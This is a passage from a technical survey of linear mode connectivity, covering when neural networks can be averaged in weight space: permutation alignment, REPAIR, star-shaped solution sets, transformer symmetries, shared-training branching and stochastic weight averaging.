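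A small gap in output also limits the loss barrier. If the loss is convex in the output and changes by at most L per unit of output, then the barrier is at most L·M·d²/8, provided the bound M holds for every input. For cross-entropy with a yes-or-no label, L is 1.

ReLU networks need a separate proof because relu has a kink at 0, where it has no second derivative. Baturin proves a bound that allows for kinks in networks with one hidden layer. Suppose r is the greatest distance, over all i, between the incoming weight vectors of neuron i in A and neuron i in B. Then the average gap between the weight average and the output average is at most r, times a measure of the size of the inputs, times the weighted average of the two networks' total absolute outgoing weights. This bound only halves when r halves, but it holds however much the two networks' outgoing weights differ. When r = 0 the gap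 is zero, so networks that share their hidden layers and differ only in the last layer can be averaged exactly.

Very wide networks can satisfy the closeness condition through lazy training, which Shevchenko and Mondelli describe as training in which the parameters hardly move but the loss still reaches zero. Lazily trained networks stay near their starting points, so two of them end up close together if they started from the same point and far apart if they started from different random points. Lazy training is also incompatible with the mean-field picture, in which neurons move well away from where they started, so the two arguments can't both apply to the same network.

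For a large trained network, M is hard to compute, and its worst-case value over all directions may be far too large to be useful. So I would read the bound as an explanation of why averaging closely related models works well, not as a guarantee for any given pair.

### Wide networks trained separately

Separately trained networks are far apart, but reordering their neurons can bring the networks close together. Suppose networks A and B have the same starting distribution and train for the same time. In the mean-field limit, their neurons are roughly independent draws from one common distribution, so with enough draws, almost every neuron in A has a nearly identical one in B. Ferbach and colleagues pair these neurons using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one pile of mass onto another as efficiently as possible. Averaging the paired neurons then changes very little.

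Their Theorem 3.1 covers networks with one hidden layer that satisfy the mean-field assumptions. Choose any tolerance ε and any failure probability δ. If the layer is wide enough, and the training steps are small enough for that width, then with probability at least 1−δ some reordering θ̃_B of network B satisfies

|λf(x; θ_A) + (1−λ)f(x; θ_B) − f(x; λθ_A + (1−λ)θ̃_B)| ≤ ε

for every λ between 0 and 1 and almost every input x. The weight average thus nearly equals the output average, and a corollary makes the loss barrier for squared error as small as desired.

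If B and C each have neurons close to those of A after reordering, they are also close to each other, so by the same proof the average of all three should work too. But the theorem only describes mixing a system with a near copy of itself, because wide networks whose neurons come from the same distribution compute nearly the same function. It does not cover two versions that have learned different tasks or goals.

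The width it requires may also be enormous. Among N random points in a d-dimensional cube, the typical distance from a point to its nearest neighbour shrinks like N^(−1/d), so halving the distance takes about 2^d times as many points, or about a thousand times as many for d = 10. For MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the factor is about 10^236 if the neurons spread out in every direction. Ferbach and colleagues argue that trained neurons occupy far fewer dimensions, and in their MNIST experiments this effective dimension correlated with linear connectivity. They also derive the widths needed for deep networks, assuming that the weights of different neurons are independent. This is true before training, but they leave open whether it remains true afterwards.

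Widening a network does not always lower the barrier, either. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhan, Li and Wu) studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. As the width grows, the barrier after reordering falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Some standard image classifiers seem to be too narrow for the theorem's conclusion to hold. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), VGG-16 and ResNet20 still had a barrier after reordering at their normal widths, and it fell to zero only when the researchers widened the networks.

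### Bent paths

A set is connected if any two of its members can be joined by a continuous path inside the set. Every convex set is connected, because the straight line is such a path, but a connected set need not be convex, as a ring shows. The perfect settings of w₂·relu(w₁·x) for the task relu(x) are also connected but not convex, since one can move between any two of them without error along the curve w₁·w₂ = 1, but not along a straight line. Zhao and colleagues prove, in their theorem on unbounded barriers, that the error on the straight line between two perfect networks can be arbitrarily large even when a path of perfect networks joins them.

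That set can also have several separate pieces. For networks without activation functions whose l weight matrices are square and invertible, Zhao and colleagues count 2^(l−1) pieces if the input and output data matrices are also invertible. For example, if a network has two layers and each weight is a single number, the pieces can be the two branches of the hyperbola w₁·w₂ = 1. When the matrices are 2×2 or larger, some reordering of the neurons brings any two perfect networks into the same piece.

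One way to guarantee connectedness for networks with activation functions is to have more neurons than training examples. Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli (2021), in *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?*, cite a theorem that the networks with loss at most c form a connected set, for every c, if the first hidden layer has at least N + 1 neurons, where N is the number of training examples. With one hidden layer, N neurons can be too few. MNIST, a small task, has 60,000 training images, so the theorem would require a first hidden layer of at least 60,001 neurons.

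Another approach considers only solutions that have more neurons than they need. Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, call a network ε-dropout stable if one can switch off at least half the neurons in each layer and rescale the rest without raising the loss by more than ε. They prove that a path of straight segments joins any two such networks, and the loss along it never exceeds the larger of their losses by more than ε. With one hidden layer, the path runs roughly as follows.

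1. Change A's last-layer weights in a straight line until half the neurons no longer affect the output. The loss is convex in the last layer's weights, so it stays below the larger of its values at the two ends.
2. Give the idle neurons the incoming weights of a halved version of B. The output does not change.
3. Shift the last layer's weights from A's half to B's half.
4. Use the idle neurons to put B's neurons in their original order, then restore the half of B that was missing.

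Step 3 fits the width-doubling construction into a network of the original size. During this step, the network computes every weighted average of the outputs of the halved A and the halved B, and its loss is at most the weighted average of the parents' losses plus ε. Two dropout-stable networks therefore have mixtures that perform well within their own architecture, but averaging the parents' weights does not produce them. These mixtures also may not keep a particular property of the parents, because dropout stability restricts only the loss, and halving a network could remove a behaviour that the loss does not measure.

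Kuditipudi and colleagues compared a related bent path with the straight line between two VGG-11 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The loss stayed fairly low along the bent path. On the straight line, accuracy fell as low as 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. They also show that some restriction on the solutions is necessary. For every width, they construct a task that a network with two hidden neurons can solve perfectly, but the networks of that width that solve it perfectly do not form a connected set.

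Wide networks can become dropout stable without special training. Under mean-field assumptions, Shevchenko and Mondelli prove that a path of seven segments joins two trained networks with one hidden layer of N neurons. They also prove that, with small enough training steps, the rise in loss along this path shrinks roughly like √(log N / N). Unlike in the theorem of Ferbach and colleagues, the two networks may have different starting distributions and training times, so they need not be near copies. In Shevchenko and Mondelli's experiments with 3,200 neurons per layer, removing half the neurons raised the error from under 2% to about 3% on MNIST, and from under 14% to under 16% on CIFAR-10.

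Ordinary networks often lack this much spare capacity. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers and found that dropout stability required about 2,000 neurons per layer on MNIST, while even 3,000 were far from enough on CIFAR-10. They prove that a weaker condition suffices, which allows the smaller networks along the path to be retrained rather than only rescaled. Under further conditions on what the layers have learned, the last two hidden layers need only about √N neurons each. In their experiments, about 200 neurons per layer were enough on MNIST and about 500 on CIFAR-10, both of which are sizes used in practice.

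Baturin makes no assumptions about training and asks how far the loss must rise on a path between any two equally good networks. The networks have one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, n inputs, no biases, and incoming weight vectors of length at most 1. The loss includes a penalty on the outgoing weights, and the rest of it must be convex in the network's output, with bounded slope. Once m is large enough, any two networks with loss at or below a fixed level can be joined by a path whose loss exceeds that level by at most a constant times m^(−1/(n−1)), provided the level is above the best loss that unlimited width could achieve. With three inputs, quadrupling the width halves this bound. With 784 inputs, halving it takes 2^783 times as many neurons, although Baturin notes that this worst-case rate may be pessimistic. With a single input, four neurons are enough for a path that never exceeds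 the level.

Baturin's experiments show how much connectedness and convexity can differ in practice. He trained small networks with one, two or four inputs and compared paths between 720 pairs of networks with at least 16 neurons each. The better of two bent paths never rose more than 0.000017 above the chosen loss level. The straight lines rose 0.0027 to 0.096 above that level, typically by more than twice the level itself. He doesn't mention reordering neurons before drawing the straight lines, so mismatched neurons may account for some of that rise. When he repeated the experiment with cross-entropy, the bent paths did less well, and the worst exceeded its level by about 80%, though there may be a lower path that his search didn't find.

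## Experiments that average networks trained separately

Theorems about very wide networks or perfect solutions do not establish what happens to ordinary-sized networks after ordinary training, so researchers test this directly. They train two networks of the same architecture from different random starting parameters and with the training examples in different random orders. Once both perform well, they test points on the line between them (Kiss and colleagues use 25) to measure the loss barrier or the corresponding drop in accuracy.

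Plain averaging usually fails. When Kuditipudi and colleagues averaged two VGG-11 classifiers, accuracy fell to 10%. *Git Re-Basin* reports that plain averaging also substantially damaged networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

One likely cause of the barrier is that the two networks have their neurons in different orders. Nothing in training makes neuron 7 of one network do the same job as neuron 7 of the other, so averaging may blend an edge detector with a colour detector. This mismatch is enough to produce a barrier, since even a copy of a network with its neurons reordered tends to average badly with the original. Researchers therefore asked whether any barrier remains once the neurons are matched.

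### The permutation conjecture

In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021), Entezari and colleagues conjectured that neuron order is essentially the only obstacle for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD is the standard training method, which bases each small step on a random batch of examples. As stated in *Git Re-Basin*, the conjecture is that most SGD solutions belong to a set of networks whose neurons can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of the networks.

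Testing this requires permutation alignment, which means reordering B's hidden neurons to match A's before averaging. There are too many orderings to try them all. A network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has about 10^3498, and ResNet50, a common image classifier, has about 10^55109. A failed search therefore proves little, because it may have missed a suitable ordering. *Git Re-Basin* concedes that this makes the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width.

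They propose three ways of searching. Weight matching, the one later work has used most, looks for the ordering of B that brings its parameter list as close as possible to A's. Reordering doesn't change the length of B's list as a vector, so the closest ordering also has the largest dot product with A's list.

1. Start with B's neurons in their existing order.
2. Choose a hidden layer at random and keep the order of all the other layers fixed. Score every possible pair of one neuron from A and one from B by multiplying their corresponding incoming and outgoing weights and adding up the products.
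3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score and reorder B's layer to match. This is the linear assignment problem, the same as giving n workers n jobs, and fast exact methods exist for it.
4. Do the same for the other hidden layers, then start again. Stop when a full round changes nothing.

No step lowers the total score, so the search must end, but the ordering it finds may not be the best. With two or more hidden layers, finding the best ordering is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

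In a small example, two networks each have two hidden neurons, written as (incoming weight, outgoing weight). Network A has neurons (1, 1) and (−1, 1), so it computes |x|. Network B has neurons (−0.9, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.9), so it computes 0.99·|x|. In the existing order, the two pairs score 0.2 and −0.2, a total of 0. With B's neurons swapped, the pairs score 2 each, a total of 4, so the algorithm makes the swap. The average then computes 0.9975·|x|. Without the swap, it would compute 0.1·relu(x), which is a tenth of |x| for positive x and zero for negative x.

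Weight matching uses no data and takes seconds to a few minutes. A second method, activation matching, runs both networks on the training examples and pairs neurons that respond alike. The third adjusts the ordering through training to reduce the loss at the midpoint. It gave slightly better results than the other two in *Git Re-Basin*, but it takes far more computation.

On MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier, and after weight matching the averaged network had a lower test loss than either parent. On CIFAR-10, according to Ito and colleagues' summary of *Git Re-Basin*, removing the barrier required networks wider than normal, by 4 times for VGG-16 and 32 times for ResNet-20. The number of weights between two hidden layers grows with the square of the width, so the wider ResNet-20 has about a thousand times as many weights as the ordinary one. On ImageNet, alignment cut the barrier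 by 67%. *Git Re-Basin* suggests that wider networks might do better there too, but does not test this.

Whether alignment works depends on how the networks were produced. *Git Re-Basin* could not find linearly connected pairs early in training. It also constructed solutions, which SGD would not normally find, that no reordering can connect without a barrier. So the conjecture could be true of all networks SGD produces but false of the set of all networks that do the task. A self-modifying system might change its parameters by a method other than SGD, and the conjecture would then give no assurance about the results.

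Most of these experiments also average two networks that learned the same thing. In one exception, the researchers split CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, into two parts. One network trained on 20% of the examples from the first fifty classes and 80% of those from the other fifty, and the second network trained on the rest. After weight matching, a mixture of the two had a lower test loss than either network, but not a higher accuracy. The mixture did worse than averaging the two networks' outputs and worse than a single network trained on all the data.

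### Lost variance and REPAIR

Alignment pairs neurons that are similar but rarely identical, and averaging them weakens their signal. Suppose that two matched units produce the values X and Y as the input varies. Both have variance v, and their correlation is ρ, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The variance of their average is

Var((X + Y)/2) = ¼(v + v + 2ρv) = ((1 + ρ)/2)·v.

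The average keeps all of the variance when the correlation ρ is 1, 70% when ρ = 0.4, and half when ρ = 0. A general mixture λX + (1−λ)Y keeps a share of 1 − 2λ(1−λ)(1−ρ), so the loss is greatest at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.4, the mixture keeps 89% of the variance.

This calculation is exact for the values that enter the first hidden layer's activation function, because averaging the weights averages those values. Deeper layers receive inputs that have already shrunk, so the losses compound. If each of 20 layers kept 70% of the variance it should have, the last would be left with 0.7^20 of it, or less than a thousandth. The biases do not shrink in the same way, so they eventually outweigh the signal from the input, and the network gives nearly the same output whatever the input.

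Jordan and colleagues (2022) correct this in *REPAIR*, short for "renormalizing permuted activations for interpolation repair". After aligning and averaging two networks, they run the averaged network on training data, then shift and rescale each unit so that its mean and standard deviation are the averages of the corresponding values in the two original networks. In the example with ρ = 0.4, the rescaling multiplies the unit's deviations from its mean by 1/√0.7, or about 1.2.

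According to Kiss and colleagues, *Git Re-Basin* removed the barrier only in very wide networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer for every input and so undoes any shrinkage that all the units share. They credit REPAIR with extending the success of alignment to networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using statistics gathered during training, and to networks with no normalisation.

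A repaired network still has the original architecture, because one can fold the shift and the rescaling into each unit's weights and bias. But its weights are no longer the average of its parents' weights. So success with REPAIR shows that a good network exists near the line between the parents, while convexity requires every network on that line to be good.

### Very wide networks without alignment

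Ito and colleagues found that sufficiently wide networks can be averaged well without reordering their neurons. They trained a plain fully connected network (MLP) and two standard image classifiers at 16 or 32 times their normal width, and compared midpoints with and without weight matching. The results follow, with standard deviations over three merges.

| Network and width | Data | Accuracy lost without alignment (points) | Accuracy lost with alignment (points) |
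|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 16× | MNIST | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| MLP, 16× | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.5 ± 0.7 | 4.9 ± 4.4 |
| VGG-11, 16× | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 ± 1.6 | 7.0 ± 3.7 |
| ResNet-20, 32× | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 2.9 |

Alignment made the average worse in three of the four cases, although the difference is clearly larger than the spread only for VGG-11. These aligned ResNets also performed worse than the barrier-free ones in *Git Re-Basin*, perhaps because the two groups trained their networks differently.

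Ito and colleagues give an explanation that resembles the construction that puts two networks side by side in one wider network. They find that a very wide network uses only a small share of its neurons strongly, and that two such networks mostly use different ones. The average of the two networks' weights then contains both networks in parallel, each in a weakened form. Suppose network A uses only its first neuron, with input and output weights (1, 1), and network B uses only its second, with weights (−1, −1), while all other weights are zero. A computes relu(x), and B computes −relu(−x). Their weight average has neurons (½, ½) and (−½, −½), so it computes x/4, which is half of the output average, x/2.

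With L layers, the midpoint of two such networks outputs (½)^L times the sum of their outputs. This shrinking does not change which label scores highest, so accuracy is unaffected, but it makes the network's confidence far too low, which raises the loss. Ito and colleagues correct this by multiplying all the logits by one constant, chosen using a fifth of the test images. After this, the loss barriers in the four cases were between 0.01 and 0.09.

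The result depends on weight decay, a training rule that keeps pulling all weights towards zero, so that neurons the network doesn't need tend to go unused. Ito and colleagues mostly set its strength to 0.003. When they lowered it to 0.0001 for VGG-11 and ResNet-20, large barriers returned, so width alone is not enough to remove them. Their experiments cover only small images and fairly simple networks.

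### One ordering for every pair

Aligning networks two at a time does not guarantee a convex set. If B needs one ordering of its neurons to mix with A and a different one to mix with C, no single copy of B mixes well with both. Including both copies of B in the set does not help, because there tends to be a barrier between them.

Three small networks are enough to produce such a conflict. Each has two inputs and two hidden neurons, and each neuron's incoming weights can be drawn as an arrow of length 1. A's arrows point at 0° and 180°, B's at 60° and 240°, and C's at 120° and 300°. All the outgoing weights are 1. Weight matching pairs A's 0° arrow with B's 60° arrow, and B's 60° arrow with C's 120° arrow. But matching A directly with C pairs A's 0° arrow with C's 300° arrow, which is closer than the 120° one. Any two of the networks can be ordered so that matched arrows are 60° apart, and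 the average of two such arrows has length 0.87. But any choice of orderings for all three leaves at least one pair of networks with matched arrows 120° apart, and their averages have length 0.5.

Sharma and colleagues distinguish weak linear connectivity, in which every pair of networks has some reordering that connects it, from strong linear connectivity, in which each network has one reordering that connects it with all the others at once. They think the earlier experiments support only the weak claim, but that their own show a little more. When they trained two networks, a single reordering kept the barrier low at every stage of training, and the same was true as they pruned weights in rounds. They also found that barriers among three networks fall as width increases, which they call the first evidence that strong connectivity may be possible under some conditions. Even if strong connectivity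 holds, averages of three or more networks would still need to be tested.

To merge many networks, *Git Re-Basin* repeatedly takes one network and aligns it to the mean of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this mean may be a poor target, because plain averages of unaligned networks are usually bad networks. The paper proposes merging in pairs instead, so that eight networks become four, then two, then one. This takes more computation, but each merge involves only two networks. The result is one particular average of the eight, which is useful to an engineer but leaves nearly all of their other mixtures untested.

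### A specially trained centre

Orderings do not conflict in a star-shaped set, because each network has to match only the centre. Sonthalia, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?*, conjecture that SGD solutions form such a set after reordering, even at widths where they do not form a convex one. This centre must itself be a good network, whereas the centres in the set Petersen and colleagues studied are constant functions.

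They do not expect an ordinary network to be a centre, so they train a network to be one. In the main experiment, they trained 50 ordinary ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and then trained a candidate centre. At the start of each pass through the data, they aligned all 50 networks to the current candidate by weight matching. At each training step, they picked one of the 50 at random and a random point on the line between it and the candidate, then adjusted the candidate to reduce the loss at that point. The centre took about six hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with half an hour for an ordinary network.

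The barriers between the finished centre and the 50 networks were essentially zero. This shows only that such a centre can be built for a given set of networks, so Sonthalia and colleagues also tested it against five networks that were not used to train it. The table gives these results and those for other architectures and datasets, some of which used fewer source networks. All losses were measured on training data, and all barriers were measured after alignment.

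| Dataset and network | Loss of ordinary networks | Loss of centre | Barrier, ordinary to ordinary | Barrier, centre to new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.383 | 0.078 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, trained with Adam | 0.001 | 0.015 | 1.368 | 0.335 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.515 | 0.131 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 0.001 | 0.059 | 1.281 | 0.336 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.001 | 0.157 | 4.634 | 1.729 |
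| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 2.905 | 0.756 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.006 | 0.635 | 6.920 | 3.735 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.711 | 1.380 | 5.948 | 2.794 |

(Adam is a widely used alternative to SGD that adapts the step size for each parameter.)

The centre has the lower barrier in every row, but some rows support a star shape much more strongly than others. In the first row, the loss at the worst point between the centre and a new network is about 0.08, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 92%, compared with about 68% at the worst point between two ordinary networks. The lines from the centre therefore stay inside the set if the limit on loss is 0.1, but not if it is 0.01. The barrier was still falling when Sonthalia and colleagues stopped at 50 source networks for lack of computing power, so a better centre may well exist.

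The ImageNet figures do not support a star shape. A classifier that gives each of the 1,000 classes an equal probability has a loss of ln 1000, or about 6.9. Between two ordinary networks the loss peaks at 0.711 + 5.948, or about 6.7, so the mixture there is hardly better than guessing. Between the centre and a new network it peaks between 3.5 and 4.2, which is much lower but still about five times the loss of an ordinary network. The centre's own loss is also nearly twice that of the ordinary networks. A star-shaped set has to contain its centre, but a set limited to networks about as good as the ordinary ones would exclude this centre. The DenseNet results on CIFAR-100 have the same two problems.

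The conjecture applies only above some unspecified width, so these failures do not refute it, and Sonthalia and colleagues present it as unproven. They tested residual networks of several widths, and at every width the barrier between an ordinary network and the centre was about a third of the barrier between two ordinary networks. At 8 times the normal width, the barriers were about 0.004 to the centre and 0.012 between ordinary networks. The evidence for a star shape is therefore strongest where pairs of ordinary networks are already nearly linearly connected.

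### Transformers and other recent models

Almost all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Language models use the transformer architecture, whose attention layers have symmetries besides reordering neurons. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus and colleagues, 2025) aligns two networks using a broader class of symmetries. Kiss and colleagues credit it with the first demonstration of linearly connected transformers.

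Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that this method still doesn't account for some symmetries inside attention. An attention layer has several heads, each with its own query and key matrices. In the original form of attention, each head has the freedom that Zhao and colleagues describe, because the inverse change to one matrix cancels any invertible change to the other. For a head of size 64, this leaves 4,096 numbers free to vary without changing the function.

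Many current language models use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on word position. The rotation comes between the query and key matrices, so a change to one matrix can be cancelled by a change to the other only if it commutes with every such rotation. Tran and colleagues prove that the remaining changes can only rotate and rescale separate pairs of coordinates, which leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096 for the same head. Rotary encoding does not restrict the cancelling changes that can be made to the matrices that produce the head's output. Because the allowed query and key changes differ, an alignment method designed for transformers with one position encoding may alter the function of transformers with another. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, whether linear connectivity appeared and how much it varied depended crucially on the position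 encoding.

Averaging separately trained language models without first aligning them fails, as it does with image classifiers. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, trained some versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with AdamW and others with Muon. Both are optimisers, which are rules for turning the gradient of the loss into a step. AdamW is a standard choice for language models, and Muon is newer. The straight line between two models had a substantial loss barrier even when both were trained with the same optimiser. The researchers did find other paths along which the loss stayed low, whether the two models were trained with the same optimiser or different ones.

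Their theory shows that such paths do not always exist. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they prove that if the layer is wide enough, the perfect solutions that satisfy one optimiser's limits on the weights form a connected set. But they construct an example with a narrow layer in which AdamW and Muon reach disconnected parts of the set of perfect solutions, so the loss rises along every path between the two networks, straight or bent. If a system changed its training method between versions, its old and new parameters might not lie in the same connected region.

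Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, studied a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step, and NanoCLIP, which matches photographs with captions. They trained two copies of each from different random starts and did not align them. To get from one copy to the other, they moved some of the first copy's layers slightly towards the second, rescaled the weights, retrained the network until its loss was low again, and repeated these steps. Moving all the layers at once did not work. The rescaling addresses a loss of variance in the weights, like the one that REPAIR corrects. If two weights are unrelated and vary equally about zero, their average has half the variance.

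Yao and colleagues found low-loss paths for both models, though several layers ended slightly short of their targets. They stress that this differs from linear connectivity. Retraining takes the network off the straight line at every step, so their result is evidence that the good networks form a connected set, but not evidence for or against that set being convex.

### Small gains near the endpoints

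Averages of aligned networks can also be slightly more accurate than the networks they came from. Kiss and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-20 classifiers on CIFAR-10 at each of several widths, aligned them in 50 pairs by weight matching, and moved each network's weights slightly towards its partner's. At 16 times the normal width, a mixture of 90% of one network and 10% of the other was on average 0.181 percentage points more accurate than the first network alone, about 18 more correct answers on 10,000 test images. The gain was 0.118 points at 8 times the normal width and 0.053 at 4 times. At the normal width and twice that width, the gains were negligible and the barriers remained large even after alignment.

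The direction of the move matters. The same short move towards an unaligned partner lowered accuracy by 0.073 points at 16 times the normal width, and a move towards a random point as far away as the aligned partner lowered it by only 0.002 points. The gains were much larger in damaged networks. When Kiss and colleagues deleted 95% of the weights, average accuracy fell from about 94.5% to 74.6%, and mixing recovered about 1.5 points.

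These gains are not evidence of convexity, because they appear near the ends of the line, while the barrier is usually highest near the middle. A good mixture of this kind also does not behave like a blend of its parents. On average, the mixture got about 60 test images per pair right that the nearer parent got wrong. The farther parent's first choice matched the mixture's on about 41 of these images, but an unrelated third network's first choice matched it on about 39. Kiss and colleagues suggest that the farther parent mainly provides a helpful direction in which to adjust the nearer one, and that the mixture does not adopt the farther parent's specific answers.

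## Experiments that average networks with a shared training history

Two networks trained from different random starts usually need their neurons reordered before averaging works, and often even that is not enough. Two copies of one network need no reordering, and before further training their average is the same network. Most versions of a self-modifying system would also descend from a common ancestor, so it matters how far such copies can diverge during further training before their average fails.

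### Branching from one network

Sharing only the random starting parameters was not enough for most of the image classifiers that Frankle and colleagues tried. They then gave the copies some shared training as well.

1. Train one network for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train each copy to the end, with its own random order of images and its own random alterations to them.
4. Measure the barrier in error rate on the straight line between the two finished copies.
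5. Repeat with other values of k.

If k is the full length of training, the copies are identical, so the barrier is zero. In every case the barrier on test images shrank as k grew, and it fell below the 2% threshold when k was still well short of the full length. Each figure below is based on nine runs, with three data orders for each of three random starts. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

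| Network | Data | Barrier vanishes from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

The number of parameters does not explain this order. LeNet and ResNet-20 have about 270,000 parameters each, and VGG-16, which has 14.7 million, needed less shared training than ResNet-20. The difficulty of the data seems to matter more. The two ImageNet networks did slightly worse on training images than the table suggests. ResNet-50 crossed the threshold later, and Inception-v3 did not cross it at any k tested.

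A larger k also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which alone could explain the result. Frankle and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by giving the copies a full-length training run after the split, regardless of k. The barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones, so they depend on the state of the network at the split.

One possible reason is that early training settles which neuron learns which part of the function. Suppose a toy network with two hidden neurons must learn |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x), and the neurons' incoming weights start at 0.01 and −0.01. The neuron with the positive weight will learn the right half of the function, and the other neuron will learn the left. A noisy early step of size 0.02 could flip both signs and swap the halves, and two copies with swapped halves average to a network that outputs 0. Once the weights have grown to 0.5 and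 −0.5, a step of that size can no longer swap them, so copies made after that point keep the same arrangement. In real networks, early training may well settle more than the order of the neurons.

### From a line to a region

In *On Convexity and Linear Mode Connectivity in Neural Networks*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2022) extended the branching design from two copies to many. They studied the convex hull of the finished copies, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

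1. Train one network for k steps, make P copies, and train each with its own data order. The finished copies are the endpoints.
2. Draw P random weights that add up to 1, with every such set of weights equally likely, and average the endpoints using them.
3. Find the endpoint nearest to this average and compare the two training losses.
4. Starting from the same endpoint, move an equal distance in a random direction and compare the losses again.
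5. Repeat many times, and record how often the average and the random move each have a lower loss than the endpoint.

The experiments covered four cases. In one, a five-layer network with sine activations learned to reproduce a recording of Bach. In the others, LeNet-5 (a small early image classifier), LeNet-5 trained using SGD with momentum (which carries over part of the previous step), and ResNet-20 learned to classify CIFAR-10 images. The LeNet-5 experiment without momentum had more than 300 endpoints. LeNet-5 with momentum had more than ten and ResNet-20 had fewer than ten, because of the compute needed for training.

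After a shared early phase of training, the results were the same on all four tasks. Averages of endpoints had a lower loss than the nearest endpoint in nearly every draw, while random moves of the same length almost always raised the loss. This rules out the explanation that the loss is flat all around each endpoint. The shared phase could also be short, since the first k that gave this result often came before the training loss had halved.

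The distance between two endpoints was of the same order as the distance the network had travelled in training. The region is therefore unlikely to look convex only because it is tiny, in the way that almost any smooth surface looks simple at a small enough scale.

Yunis and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the region spans. P points can span at most P−1 dimensions, just as three points span at most a plane. The endpoints spanned all P−1 in every task, and with 300 endpoints the spread showed no sign of vanishing along the least important directions. The endpoints of independent noisy runs would rarely lie exactly in fewer dimensions, so the count alone proves little. It is more informative that the spread shrank gradually, without a sharp drop after the first few directions. LeNet-5 has tens of thousands of parameters, so the 299 dimensions spanned by 300 endpoints are a small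 fraction of the dimensions in its parameter space.

If every mixture has a loss no higher than that of its nearest endpoint, then any limit on loss that all the endpoints meet, all their mixtures meet too. This is what convexity requires of the set of good networks, at least for mixtures of these endpoints. However, the random draws do not cover all mixtures equally well. With 300 endpoints, the largest random weight averages only about 2%, so nearly every draw blends many networks and lands close to the middle of the region. A half-and-half blend of two endpoints would almost never come up. The draws for ResNet-20, which has few endpoints, are more varied.

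The loss within this region need not be a convex function. Yunis and colleagues measured its curvature during training and almost always found some direction in which it bends downwards, though only slightly compared with the steepest upward bend. They also compared pairs of possible next steps from the same point. From early in training onwards, the loss midway between the two steps was usually below the average of their losses. Neither measure changed noticeably at the k where the convex region appears. There is strong evidence that the region exists, but no simple measure of curvature predicts when it will appear.

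### How alike the endpoints are

Yunis and colleagues tested whether the endpoints of a region mix well because they are nearly the same function. They measured the share of training images that every endpoint classifies correctly. For both versions of LeNet-5, this share was well below the accuracy of a single endpoint, and it was lower still when they included the endpoints of several separate regions. Yet accuracy rose inside each region, so the mixtures must have correctly classified many images on which the endpoints disagreed.

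The paper concludes that whether networks can be averaged is only loosely related to how similar their functions are. The evidence for this is weaker than its abstract suggests. ResNet-20 fits its training data almost perfectly, so its endpoints shared more than 99% of the images, both within a region and across regions. For LeNet-5, the number of endpoints also affects the count, because adding a network can only remove images from the shared set. If 300 networks each classified a random 70% of the images correctly, almost no image would be classified correctly by all of them, even though any two would share 49%. Agreement between pairs of endpoints would be a better measure.

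The low agreement across regions bears on the permutation conjecture. If one region were simply a reordered copy of another, the two regions' networks would compute the same functions and get the same images right. Yunis and colleagues infer that reordering either does not fully explain how the regions are related or preserves the networks' answers on only a small set of images.

### Averaging along a single run

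Practitioners already used shared history before anyone mapped these regions. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) proposed stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages successive states of a network from a single training run. The procedure depends on the learning rate, the number that scales each training step. People normally reduce this rate towards the end of training.

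1. Train a network in the usual way for about three quarters of the normal time.
2. Continue with a fairly high constant learning rate, or with one that repeatedly falls and jumps back up, so that the network keeps moving.
3. Save a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) at the end of each epoch, or at each low point of the learning rate.
4. Keep a running average. If n checkpoints have gone into the average w̄ and the next one is w, the new average is (n·w̄ + w)/(n + 1).
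5. If the network uses batch normalisation, run the averaged network over the training data once to recompute the statistics.

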